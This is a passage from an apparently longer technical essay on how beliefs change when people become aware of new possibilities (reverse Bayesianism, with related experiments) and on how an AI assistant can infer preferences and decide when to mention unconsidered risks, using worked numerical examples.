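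Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Suppose the guest hears the singer shout something that proves there is another tenant. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, but an old friend who has often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither guest had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani infers that the difference in surprise comes from an unconscious attitude, possibly even an unconscious probability. If people do have such probabilities, ordinary conditioning can explain many of the changes in their beliefs when they become aware of something new.

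But the guest's conscious beliefs may be enough to explain the astonishment. An old friend believes the flat is small and its residents share all their news, so another tenant seems very unlikely as soon as the idea comes up. Mahtani also leaves aside people who acquire a radically new concept. The proposal therefore suits the peanut shopper, who knew about plain packs and missed one, better than it suits somebody who couldn't have formed the thought.

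### Is every discovery a refinement?

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the distinction between refinement and expansion. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories is about to unwrap a book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Most philosophers would say that her list of possibilities expands when she learns about short stories. In de Canson's view, she already had the possibility "something other than a novel or poems", and it has now split into "short stories" and "something other than all three". In this view, becoming more aware means drawing finer distinctions within a space of possibilities that never changes.

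The argument relies on standard Bayesian theory, in which anyone who assigns a probability to "a novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation. If the probability space covers everything that could be true, that negation includes short stories, even if that person can't name them.

An example from Schipper fits this view. Someone drawing balls from an urn gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. After drawing a green ball, she might give red 1/2, blue 1/4, green 1/16 and "yet another colour" 3/16. The probability of green comes entirely from the 1/4 she had given to "a new colour", so red and blue keep their exact probabilities as well as their ratio.

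On de Canson's view, Mahtani's cases are also no longer formally alike. If the guest allowed for somebody else from the start, the probabilities might have been 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for somebody else. The person watching the coin would have had 0.5 for heads, 0.3 for a lion and 0.2 for tails with some other design. These starting points differ, but in both cases the right update keeps every old probability and names what was previously "something else".

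De Canson points out another advantage, which is that every old possibility survives, so it is clear what it means to compare its probability before and after. That is a step towards stating reverse Bayesianism properly, but the view doesn't by itself show that the rule is correct. The filmgoer's discovery was already a refinement, and it still changed her view of thrillers and comedies. The approach also needs people to have a usable probability for "something I haven't thought of", and it is disputed whether they can.

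### Learning from the discovery itself

People often become aware of a new possibility and receive new evidence at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a rule for such cases, called extended Bayesianism. For example, a patient knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C, and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He can't condition on this directly, because he had no probability for C2.

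Under Piermont's rule, the patient first extends his old beliefs to the new possibilities, perhaps by giving C1 and C2 a probability of 1/8 each. He then drops C2 and scales up the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news didn't rule out any part of either.

The result depends on how he divides C. If he thinks nearly all cases of C are C1, the probability of A stays close to 1/2. If he thinks nearly all of them are C2, it rises to almost 2/3. The rule allows anything in between. But an observer can still test whether he follows it without knowing how he divided C. If the news rules out no part of $E$, then for any other old possibility $F$ that he still thinks possible,

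$$\frac{P(E)}{P(F)} \le \frac{P^+(E)}{P^+(F)}$$

and the two sides are equal if the news rules out no part of $F$ either. So if he was equally willing to buy insurance against A and against B at certain prices before the call, he should be equally willing afterwards. His interest in insurance against C may fall.

This gives the two-step defence of reverse Bayesianism more substance, at least when a person learns something at the second step. But the rule sometimes allows almost any change in belief. Suppose the couple become aware of festivals and learn at the same time that there will be one on their night. This rules out part of "dry" and part of "wet". If they divide their old probabilities as in the first table, the probability of a dry night falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If they think that towns hold festivals only in dry weather, it rises to 1. Both answers are consistent with the same old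 beliefs. Piermont uses the term "paradigm shift" for evidence like this, which rules out only part of each possibility the person had thought of, and argues that a theory of rational belief shouldn't restrict how people respond to it.

Becoming aware of something can also be informative even if you don't learn whether it is true. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes someone who believes he has probably thought of everything relevant. He sees another person act strangely and concludes that she is irrational. Then he becomes aware of something he had missed. He now knows that his picture of the situation was incomplete, so it is more likely that she had a good reason.

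In their model, the states a person considers possible can contain "shadow propositions", placeholders for things he can't describe. When he becomes aware of something new, he discards the states that have no placeholder for it. In the remaining states, he replaces one of the placeholders with the new proposition, and he scales up the probabilities of these states so that they sum to 1. Suppose he is 90% sure that he has thought of everything. He thinks another person has a 10% chance of being rational if he has thought of everything, and a 60% chance if he hasn't. Before the discovery, his probability that she is rational is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 15\%$. The discovery rules out the first case, so the probability becomes 60%.

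Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 15%, since he was aware of both "rational" and "irrational" all along. Halpern and Piermont therefore think the rule is unsuitable for people who reflect on their own unawareness. But their model would place no constraint on his new beliefs if he had been completely certain that he had thought of everything.

People also have to interpret what they have become aware of. Halpern and Piermont consider restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F and can choose whether to display them. According to a standard argument in economics, nearly all will, because customers assume that a restaurant that doesn't display its grade has a bad one. That argument doesn't work for customers who have never heard of the grades. If a restaurant displays a B, these customers learn that grades exist, but they may think B is the lower of two grades. A restaurant that expects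 this reaction may prefer not to display its B, even though B is better than average.

A person who hears of a new possibility from someone else can also ask why they brought it up. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, a 2025 paper, studies a principal who offers contracts to an agent without knowing the agent's costs, and who may become aware of higher costs than she had imagined. Considering what the agent stood to gain might give her good reason to rule out some of the costs she is now aware of, so the paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to those she can't rule out.

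### A small doubt about the old beliefs

Under reverse Bayesianism, people who become aware of something new should still trust the probability ratios they held before. Schipper expects the rule to become more useful in economics but questions whether people should have that much confidence in their earlier ratios. A preliminary note from October 2025 shows how a very small doubt can lead to an apparent violation of the rule.

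Suppose a woman is 99% confident that a dry night and a wet night each have probability 1/2. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that the probabilities are 2/3 for dry and 1/3 for wet. She acts on the view she finds most likely instead of averaging the two, so she treats dry and wet as equally probable.

Now she becomes aware of festivals, and each view has to say how likely they are. The rule leaves this open, so a single view can have many successors. Suppose the first view has 100 successors, all of which keep dry and wet equally likely. They put the chance of a festival at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The rival view has just one successor, which gives the four combinations of weather and festival the probabilities 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the first table. (Schipper's draft prints other figures at this point, but they don't preserve the rival view's ratio of two to one.)

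If she divides her 99% equally among the 100 successors, each gets 0.99%. The rival's only successor keeps the full 1%, which makes it the most likely hypothesis. She adopts it and now treats a dry night as twice as likely as a wet one. She has applied the rule both to each view and to her confidence in the views, since each view's successors together have the same weight as the original view, but to an observer she appears to have broken it. The same thing happens if she starts with a smaller doubt, as long as the first view has correspondingly more successors.

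The result depends on her picking one hypothesis. If she averaged over the hypotheses instead, the probability of a dry night would be $0.99 \times 1/2 + 0.01 \times 2/3$, or about 0.502, both before and after. The result also depends on how finely she divides the successors of each view, which seems arbitrary. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most likely hypothesis isn't fully Bayesian, and suggests that the argument can be read as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a generalization of it. In the generalization, people can drop their old worldview when a new idea undermines it, even without new data. Schipper thinks this is more likely with experiences and ideas that transform a person's outlook than with routine discoveries.

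### What people do in experiments

Some evidence suggests that people behave in both of these ways. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants didn't systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new world still contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one.

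A 2020 version of their paper describes two experiments of the first kind. In one, participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190, but they didn't know how many of each there were. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth €0.05 each. After the draws, participants estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn that nobody had mentioned, revealed that it contained a new prize, and added its contents to the first urn.

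All the old balls were still there, so the ratio between the old prizes should have stayed at 24 to 36. If the second urn had held 40 balls, the true shares would have fallen from 40% and 60% to 24% and 36%. On average, participants' estimates were consistent with keeping the ratio. Before the surprise, they gave unseen prizes a probability of zero on average, but afterwards they allowed for further unseen prizes. They also asked a higher price for a draw after the surprise, even when the new prize was low, and a higher price still when it was high.

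In the other experiment, participants drew marbles one by one from an urn without knowing which colours it contained, and the experimenters asked them directly how likely "any other possible outcome" was. New colours were easier to anticipate in this experiment, and about a third of participants still expected one after 30 draws. Participants' estimates again agreed with reverse Bayesianism on average, and many participants followed it exactly.

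These results are good evidence that people can take in something new without disturbing the rest of their beliefs. But Steele and Stefánsson would also keep the ratios in these urn cases, because adding balls with a new prize gives no information about the proportions of the old ones. Becker and colleagues also describe the rule as a requirement of rationality in such cases. The experiments therefore can't show whether people follow the plain rule or the restricted one. Cases like the other tenant or the Stonehenge coin would be a better test, because there the plain rule leaves no probability for the new possibility. The participants also already knew what prizes and colours were. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that it is virtually impossible to create something objectively unforeseeable in a laboratory, so their results provide little evidence about people who acquire a new concept.

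The finding about changes of regime suggests that an observer should be careful about relying on a person's old beliefs. If the couple treat the festival as one more thing that can happen on a town square, the observer can still rely on what it knew about their other expectations. But they may decide that the town isn't the sleepy place they took it for, and also revise their views of its traffic, bars and prices. An observer that assumed those views hadn't changed would then mistake part of the revision for a new dislike of town squares.

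## How should an assistant revise its view of a person whose awareness has grown?

When the shopper first notices pack B, her list of options grows, but the assistant's stays the same because it already knew about B. It only has to revise its view of her, which it can do by ordinary conditioning. It starts with probabilities for what she might want and what she might have noticed, watches what she does next, and applies Bayes' rule.

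Reverse Bayesianism is used here as one hypothesis about how the person's beliefs changed when her awareness grew, not as the assistant's own rule. The assistant can give it a high or low probability, like any other hypothesis about her.

### The shopper chooses again

After the shopper's first purchase of A, an assistant that allowed an even chance that she had missed B was 63% confident that she likes flashy packs. It now shows her pack B. If we ignore any influence this has on her, the assistant learns nothing about her taste by showing her the pack, so its confidence stays at 63%. But it knows that she has both packs in mind, so it can apply the Boltzmann rule to her next purchase, with the usual probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

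If she switches to B, the probability that she likes flashy packs becomes

$$\frac{0.63 \times 0.12}{0.63 \times 0.12 + 0.37 \times 0.88} = 0.19$$

and if she stays with A, it becomes

$$\frac{0.63 \times 0.88}{0.63 \times 0.88 + 0.37 \times 0.12} = 0.93$$

The same calculation for other assumptions about the first purchase gives these results:

| What the assistant assumed about the first purchase | Probability that she likes flashy packs, after that purchase | If she then switches to B | If she stays with A |
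|---|---|---|---|
| She saw both packs | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| She had an even chance of noticing B | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| She saw only A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

An assistant that assumed she was always aware of both packs treats her purchases before and after the switch as equal evidence for opposite tastes. Its estimate returns to 50% for each taste, although she bought B the only time she is known to have compared the packs.

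Her second purchase also changes how the assistant should interpret the first. After she bought A, the probability that she had missed B was 2/3. If she switches as soon as she sees B, that probability rises to 0.83, because an oversight explains the switch better than a lapse does. If she stays with A, it falls to 0.56. This matters for other products too, because a shopper who missed one plain pack may have missed other things on the same shelf.

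These figures assume that she judges B as she would judge a familiar pack, but people also buy new things out of curiosity. If 30% of shoppers try any new pack once, whatever their taste, the probability that she likes flashy packs is 0.41 after a switch to B, instead of 0.19. If she stays with A, that probability is still 0.93, because curiosity can't explain why someone didn't buy the new pack. So the assistant should wait for a second purchase of B before it concludes much from the first.

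### Why old choices need dates

The assistant must remember what she was aware of when she made each choice. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be her choices in order and $S_t$ the options she considered at choice $t$. Then

$$P(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(r) \sum_{S_1, \dots, S_n} P(S_1, \dots, S_n \mid r) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(c_t \mid r, S_t)$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities of all the reward functions add up to one. This is the earlier formula for averaging over consideration sets, extended to a series of choices. Once the assistant has shown her B, it can give weight only to series in which B is present from then on, at least until she might have forgotten it. But the earlier sets stay as they were.

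An assistant could easily make the mistake of interpreting a person's old choices as if she had always known what she knows now. Suppose the shopper bought A for ten weeks when she had seen nothing else, and has bought B in each of the three weeks since the assistant showed it to her. When she knows both packs, each purchase of A multiplies the odds that she likes flashy packs by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and each purchase of B divides them by the same amount. Her ten early purchases give no evidence about her taste because she knew only A, so the odds are $e^6$ to 1, or about 400 to 1, that she is thrifty. If the assistant updates her profile to "knows A and B" and reinterprets all thirteen purchases on that basis, it will calculate odds of $e^{14}$ to 1, more than a million to one, that she likes flashy packs. She would have to buy B for seven more weeks before the assistant's odds were even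 again.

To avoid this mistake, the assistant only has to discard the conclusions that depended on the couple having thought of street festivals. Discarding everything from before the discovery would waste evidence. The couple were already comparing hotels by price and comfort before they had heard of festivals, and those comparisons are still evidence of how they weigh the two.

### Reverse Bayesianism as a hypothesis about the couple

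The shopper's case is simple because she can judge the new pack as soon as she sees it. But when somebody becomes aware of an event, her beliefs about other things may also change, and the assistant needs some view of how they change.

Suppose the couple can book an evening boat trip for $15. If they enjoy boat trips, it is worth $30 to them on a dry evening and nothing on a wet one, which averages to $20 because they think a dry evening has a probability of 2/3. Based on their past bookings, the assistant is 90% confident that they enjoy such trips. Then they hear about the town's street festival, which celebrates the start of the autumn rains, and turn the trip down.

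Under reverse Bayesianism, the couple should still give a dry evening a probability of 2/3, because the festival only splits their old possibilities more finely. If they enjoy boat trips, they should still want this one, so the assistant has to attribute their refusal to either a lapse or a dislike of boats. With $\beta = 2$ and rewards in tens of dollars, a couple who enjoy boat trips refuse this one with probability 0.27, and a couple who get nothing from them refuse it with probability 0.95. The refusal therefore lowers the assistant's confidence that they enjoy boat trips from 90% to 72%.

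But the festival may have made the couple think of rain. If they now give a dry evening a probability of only 1/3, the trip is worth $10 to them, and they turn it down with probability 0.73 even if they love boats. An assistant that gives this explanation the same initial weight as reverse Bayesianism ends up 83% confident that they enjoy boat trips. It also lowers the probability that they kept their old ratios.

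The assistant's own forecast for the evening doesn't change, because it knew about the festival and the season before the couple did and has learned nothing new about the weather. If the couple had local knowledge, their refusal might give the assistant reason to expect rain, but it would again update by ordinary conditioning.

### Did her wants stay the same?

In these calculations, the person's wants stay fixed as her awareness grows. If her wants can change in any way when she discovers a new possibility, her earlier choices are no evidence of what she wants now, even if the assistant knows exactly when she made them.

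The economic theories make the same assumption in order to tell beliefs from tastes. In Li's model, it is the axiom of foreseen consequences. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be any two lotteries over known prizes, and let $\succsim_1$ and $\succsim_2$ stand for "at least as good as" before and after the person's awareness grows. The axiom is

$$l_1 \succsim_1 l_2 \iff l_1 \succsim_2 l_2$$

so she ranks the lotteries in the same way at both times. It allows Li to use one utility function for both periods, and any change in how she bets on rain must then come from her beliefs. Without it, somebody who used to pay $4 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and now pays only $3, might think rain less likely or might have become more cautious about risk.

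Karni and Vierø call their version invariant risk preferences. If $C$ is the set of consequences a person knew before and $C'$ is the set she knows afterwards, she has to keep the same ranking only for lotteries over $C \cap C'$, the consequences in both sets. Her new utility function therefore agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied, and it can give a new consequence any value. Her ranking of actions can still change. Karni and Vierø's example is the arrival of syphilis in Europe after Columbus's voyages, which added a new consequence to sex. A European who became more careful as a result could still have valued the consequences he already knew about as he did before.

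This assumption is modest for the shopper, who can judge pack B by price and quantity. It helps much less with the flat-hunter who had never thought about soundproofing. She used to see one consequence, "a flat of this size at this rent", and now sees two, a quiet flat and a noisy one. The old consequence is no longer among those she considers, so the axiom doesn't apply to it. An assistant has to infer from her new choices how much she values quiet.

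Li considers the axiom natural for bets with cash prizes, but even then it assumes that a dollar is worth just as much in the states the bettor hadn't foreseen as in the others. In cases like Bob's holiday in California, Li thinks it is hard to separate beliefs from preferences at all.

### Testing for a change in attitudes to risk

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested part of this assumption with 437 participants, nearly all students. In each of 48 rounds, a participant chose between a lottery and a sure payment of between $9.00 and $16.50. The first 16 rounds and the last 16 used the same fully described lottery, with prizes from $0 to $21 and an average of $13.39. The groups differed only in the middle 16 rounds.

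In those rounds the lottery could pay $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25. The control group saw all five prizes. The group of most interest saw only the top three and had no hint of the others, so the lottery seemed to pay at least $14, but it paid $0 or $8 about a third of the time. When it did, a red message beginning "Surprise!" revealed the missing prize. Two more groups knew that some prizes were hidden, and a fifth saw every prize but not how likely the two lowest were. Ma and Schipper described each prize as so many times as likely as another, because probabilities for only three of the five prizes would not have added up to one, which would have revealed that some were missing.

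They then compared the groups by certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a participant finds as good as the lottery. In the last 16 rounds, the group that had met the surprise prizes differed from the control group by an estimated 4 cents, with a standard error of 26 cents. Neither this group nor the two that knew of hidden prizes differed significantly from the control group, and the change from the first rounds to the last didn't differ significantly either. The only significant result was for the group with unknown likelihoods, among the minority of participants whose choices were consistent in both phases.

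The figures in cents are rough. Ma and Schipper report group averages of around $7, which is below the smallest sure payment on offer, so the scale may be off. In the last phase, about 40% of participants also switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payments in a way that no single certainty equivalent can explain. With so much noise, an effect of 50 cents in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

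Schipper had often relied on the assumption in theoretical work but didn't expect it to survive an experiment. The two therefore designed what they call a "weak" test, in which a failure would have been strong evidence against the assumption and a pass is only mild evidence for it. The test used one lottery, whose hidden outcomes were ordinary sums of money.

An earlier experiment by the economist Friederike Mengel and two colleagues found that people became more risk averse after making choices with hidden information. Ma and Schipper suspect that the experiment's design explains this result. The lotteries had seven outcomes in the first part and only two in the second, so participants who had encountered hidden outcomes may have suspected that more were missing. If so, they chose more cautiously because of that suspicion, not because their attitude to risk had changed.

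Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, exposed people to unawareness more naturally, with a task whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise, so someone shown a solution can see at once that she had missed it. More exposure did not, by itself, affect how much risk people took afterwards. But people with more exposure were more cautious when the researchers described the risk in terms of the earlier task than when they described it neutrally. In the control group, the description made no difference.

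The same two researchers had registered an online experiment that fits this account, *Unawareness and risk* (Augusto de Araujo and Piermont, 2019), with 650 planned participants in six groups. Each participant decided how much money to put into a gamble with an even chance of tripling it or losing it. Some read about the odds in terms of the earlier task, and the others in terms of a coin flip.

If people had become more cautious about risk in general, they would have been more cautious with the coin flip too. Their caution seems to be tied to the setting in which they discovered that they had missed something, and a suspicion that they are still missing something would explain it well. Similarly, if the couple avoid town squares after hearing about festivals, part of the reason may be that they wonder what else goes on there. An assistant that attributes their avoidance entirely to noise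 will overestimate how much they mind noise, and may turn down a lively hotel that is quiet at night and that they would have liked.

### Discoveries that change what people care about

Both experiments concern attitudes to gambles for money. A person could keep the same attitude to a coin flip and still come to care about different things. Ma and Schipper doubt that a few hidden prizes compare with a transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience, such as becoming a parent, that changes people's values in ways they could not have judged beforehand. They cite field studies in which people reportedly became more risk averse after exposure to violence or war, as did American banks after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. People in a war become aware of new dangers, but they also lose relatives and homes, so these studies can't isolate the effect of awareness.

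Schipper trusts reverse Bayesianism less after transformative discoveries, and an assistant could sensibly also be less confident after such discoveries that a person's wants have stayed the same. For example, a homeowner's wants probably stay the same if she reads about earthquakes in a leaflet, but they may change if she has to be dug out of a collapsed house.

The assistant can allow for this by assigning some probability to a person's wants changing when they discover a new option. Suppose there is a 10% chance that seeing pack B reset the shopper's taste, with either taste equally likely. If she switches to B after buying A once, the probability that she now likes flashy packs is 0.18, compared with 0.19 without the allowance, so the estimate barely changes.

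Allowing for a change in taste can also hide a mistake. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumed that she had seen both packs during her ten weeks of buying A. If it allows a 10% chance of a new taste, three purchases of B lower its confidence that she likes flashy packs to about 5%. It now recommends the right peanuts, but it thinks she used to love flashy packaging and has become thrifty. It therefore won't recognise that she was overpaying for those ten weeks. It may also expect her thrift to fade, or treat her as a person whose tastes are easily changed.

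Karni and Vierø's axiom suggests telling the two stories apart by looking at options she knew both before and after her awareness grew. Suppose she has compared two brands of crackers for years, one flashy and one cheap. If her taste changed when she saw pack B, she should switch from the flashy crackers to the cheap ones at about the same time. If she was thrifty all along and just hadn't noticed a pack of peanuts, she will have been buying the cheap crackers from the start. The check works only if the two tastes would lead to different choices among familiar options, so it can't help with the flat-hunter, whose old choices never involved soundproofing.

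### People who are still learning what they like

The shopper's behaviour may also have changed because she needed time to find out which pack she preferred, even though she knew about both and her taste was fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of somebody who samples many genres of film before deciding that thrillers are best. In its model, a learner acts repeatedly and sees how rewarding each action is. An observer sees only the actions and tries to work out the true reward function, $R^*$, which never changes.

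The first kind of learner in the paper is "no-regret". Let $m$ be the reward of the best action and $a_t$ the action she takes at step $t$. Her regret after $T$ steps is

$$\big(m - R^*(a_1)\big) + \big(m - R^*(a_2)\big) + \dots + \big(m - R^*(a_T)\big)$$

which is how much more she would have got by taking the best single action throughout. She counts as no-regret if this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

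An observer of such a learner can do well by simply assuming that her last action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an assistant that copies her one step late loses at most 1 more in total than she does. But the observer can't be sure of learning anything else about her preferences. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. She has no regret if that action is the only good one, and none if all actions are equally good, so no method of inferring her preferences from her behaviour can be right in both cases.

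The no-regret model leaves some room for growing awareness. Suppose a shopper buys A every week for 20 weeks, discovers B, and buys B from then on. If B is worth 1 more to her than A, her total regret stops at 20, and her average loss shrinks towards zero over time. If she never discovers B, her regret grows by 1 every week, so she isn't a no-regret learner. The no-regret assumption therefore rules out lasting unawareness of a better option, and an observer who relies on it will wrongly conclude from her purchases that A is her favourite.

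The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to her current estimate $\hat{R}_t$ of the reward. Her estimates have to improve fast enough that her total error also grows more slowly than $T$. Because she sometimes picks her second and third choices, she reveals more than her favourite. The observer records the share of the time, $p_t(a)$, that she has taken each action so far, and runs the Boltzmann rule backwards:

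$$R_t(a) - R_t(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}$$

where $R_t$ is the observer's estimate of the reward, and $a$ and $b$ are any two actions. The paper proves that if the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so that its average error also shrinks towards zero. The bound is looser when she rarely takes some of the actions.

However, the set of actions is fixed from the start, and the guarantee applies only once she has tried them all. Before then, some $p_t(a)$ is zero, and the formula puts that action infinitely far below the others. The learner's side of the model has the same problem. If she has never thought of B, she buys it with probability zero, which the Boltzmann rule can produce only if her estimate of B is infinitely bad. One such week makes her total error infinite, which the model doesn't allow.

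The observer's method also ignores when each purchase was made. Suppose the thrifty shopper buys A for 50 weeks without having noticed B, and then, knowing both, buys B 44 times and A six times in the next 50 weeks. From the totals of 56 for A and 44 for B, with $\beta = 2$, the method estimates that A is better by 0.12. Using only the last 50 weeks gives the right answer, that B is better by 1. The effect of the early weeks fades with more data, but even after she has known both packs for 950 weeks, more than 18 years, the estimated advantage of B is only about 0.82.

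A person learning what she likes and a person discovering which options exist can produce similar records, but they need different help. The film fan will eventually try thrillers if she keeps sampling, so an observer can reasonably wait for her choices to settle. The shopper may never look at the bottom shelf, so an assistant that copies her latest choice will keep bringing her pack A until she finds B by herself.

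## When should an assistant mention something the person has not thought of?

The assistant could show the shopper pack B, since she needs only a moment to judge it by price and quantity. Deciding whether to mention a risk is harder, because the person may then badly misjudge how likely it is.

### A true statement that makes a choice worse

Suppose a traveller has planned a week on an island. The week is worth 10 to her, but there is a 0.1% chance that a volcano there will erupt, which would cost her 100. It has never occurred to her that this could happen. A week on the mainland is worth 9. On average the island is worth

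$$10 - 0.001 \times 100 = 9.9$$

so she has already made the better choice. Now the assistant asks whether she has thought about eruptions. If she gives an eruption probability $q$, the island is worth $10 - 100q$ in her eyes, and she switches to the mainland if $q$ is above 1%. She then loses 0.9, although the assistant told her nothing false.

Her earlier beliefs don't determine $q$, because reverse Bayesianism leaves the probability of a new possibility open. She follows the rule whether she puts an eruption at 0.1% and keeps her plan or puts it at 5% and cancels. So even an assistant that knows all her old probabilities, and is certain that she follows the rule, can't predict how she will respond to a bare mention.

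Mentioning eruptions might still be worthwhile, because the assistant may not know how much she would mind one. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that she would lose 2,000 in an eruption, perhaps because she has a heart condition and couldn't reach a hospital. If so, the island is worth only 8 to her, and she would be better off on the mainland. Suppose also that half of the people who hear about eruptions correctly judge the chance of one to be 0.1%, while the other half put it at 5%.

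| What the assistant does | Average result if an eruption would cost her 100 (80% likely) | If it would cost her 2,000 (20% likely) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 9.90 | 8.00 | 9.52 |
| Mentions eruptions without a probability | 9.45 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| Mentions eruptions with a probability she trusts | 9.90 | 9.00 | 9.72 |

The bare mention protects the traveller with a heart condition but scares off half the others. With these numbers, it is better than saying nothing only if fewer than 28% of people overestimate the risk.

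If the assistant gives her a probability she trusts, the loss disappears, because she can work out for herself which place is better for her. Her choice is also better evidence of what she wants. If she accepts the figure of 0.1% and still switches, avoiding an eruption must be worth more than 1,000 to her. If she switches after the assistant merely mentions eruptions, she may dread them or may only have overestimated their probability.

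However, the assistant's figure changes her decision only if she trusts it much more than her own. If her guess is 5% and the assistant's is 0.1%, she must give the assistant's at least 82% of the weight to keep her plan. If she weights them equally, she arrives at 2.55% and cancels anyway. Trusting the assistant that much is dangerous if it is wrong. If the true chance were 2%, she would choose an island worth 8 when she could have had 9.

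People can also misunderstand what they hear. In Halpern and Piermont's numerical example, restaurants can display a hygiene grade. A customer who has never heard of the grades values a meal at 1, 2 or 3, depending on the restaurant's quality. She gives these qualities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so she expects a meal to be worth 1.75 on average. A restaurant of middle quality then displays its grade. If she realises that there are three grades, she now values the meal at 2. If she thinks there are only two, and that this is the lower one, her valuation falls to 1.33. An owner who cares about her average valuation should therefore display the grade only if there is at least a 62.5% chance that she will understand it. An assistant meant to help her choose well would explain the whole scale.

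### When the better-informed side wants something else

Economists have mostly studied cases in which the better-informed side has its own interests. Some of their results do not hold in an assistance game, where the human and the assistant share one reward function.

*Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) presents the model closest to the traveller's case. An announcer knows everything that might happen and can mention some of it to a decision maker before she acts. Ozbay introduces an equilibrium concept, with a refinement, to govern how likely the decision maker thinks the new possibilities are. If she suspects that the announcer gains from frightening her, she has reason to discount what she hears.

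Shared interests can create another problem. If the traveller trusts her assistant to mention only what should change her plans, she will infer from the word "eruption" alone that the chance is above 1%, and she will cancel. A well-meaning assistant therefore has even more reason to give the probability along with the risk.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* studies people who hire an expert, such as a homeowner hiring a contractor to remodel her house. She doesn't know the contractor's costs, and she has never conceived of some of the possible ones. Before she offers him a choice of contracts, he can tell her about possible costs she has not thought of. If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such costs tells her, because otherwise she would offer him nothing worth accepting. When there are three possible costs and she is unaware of the highest,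 the two lower-cost types of contractor also want to tell her about it. A $20,000 job looks expensive beside a $10,000 one but reasonable beside a $30,000 one, and both types end up with more profit. With more than three possible costs, some of the lower-cost contractors may prefer to keep quiet, since she may concentrate on the high costs and stop offering a contract designed for contractors like them.

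If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her about them, because even the cheapest contractor does better under the contracts she would offer without knowing. They stay silent only because their interests conflict with hers over price. A contractor who shared her goals would tell her that the work could be cheaper.

A conflict of interest also explains the selective disclosure in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024). For example, suppose a company director lets a procurement manager choose equipment. Products range in quality from 0 to 1, and the ideal quality depends on the job, which only the manager will see. For a job of type $\theta$, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the manager wants quality $\theta$ and the director wants a slightly lower and cheaper quality, $\theta - \beta$. Each dislikes a product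 in proportion to the square of its distance from their own ideal. The director gives the manager a list of approved products, which can include only those she knows. Before she writes it, and before he sees the job, he can tell her about others.

A director who knew every product would approve everything up to a cap $\hat{y}$, given by

$$\hat{y} = \mathbb{E}[\theta - \beta \mid \theta \ge \hat{y}]$$

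which is her average ideal for the jobs at or above the cap. In this example the formula gives $\hat{y} = 1 - 2\beta$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, the cap is 0.8. Now suppose that she knows no products near 0.8. The manager does best by hiding everything between about 0.72 and 0.88 and revealing the rest. She then approves everything up to 0.72 and also the product at 0.88. It is no further from 0.8 than the next best product, and without it he would have to use 0.72 for the most demanding jobs. By hiding the moderate products, he gets permission to buy one that she would otherwise have ruled out.

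The hidden band is wider when the manager's and director's interests are further apart. In this example it extends about $0.83\beta$ on either side of the cap, so it shrinks to nothing as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the director already knows the product at exactly 0.8, the manager reveals everything, because he can no longer get anything above the cap.

Auster and Pavoni also report a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors that fits this prediction. Less knowledgeable investors said advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. This evidence is only suggestive, since people who know little about finance may remember fewer of the products they saw.

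Judging by two related models, the people who most need to hear about a possibility may be the least likely to be told. In Lei and Zhao's *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (2021), a financial expert tells an investor about every possible state of the world if the investor already knows many of them, but tells a less aware investor about only some or none. In Li, Peitz and Zhao's *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (2014), a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's possible adverse effects when more customers are unaware of them. An assistant that shared the person's goals would have neither motive for withholding possibilities.

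But the usual definition of an assistance game, given in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), assumes that the human and the robot share goals and also know the same prior over the initial state. Someone who has never conceived of a possibility cannot know a prior that includes it. The traveller and her assistant had the same goals, but a bare mention still left her worse off on average.

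### A question is also a mention

Recent work on assistants asks when to put a question to the user, which is a closely related decision. The usual tool is the value of information, meaning how much better the assistant expects to do once it has the answer. When the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts, and acting itself costs nothing, the rule used by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is to ask if

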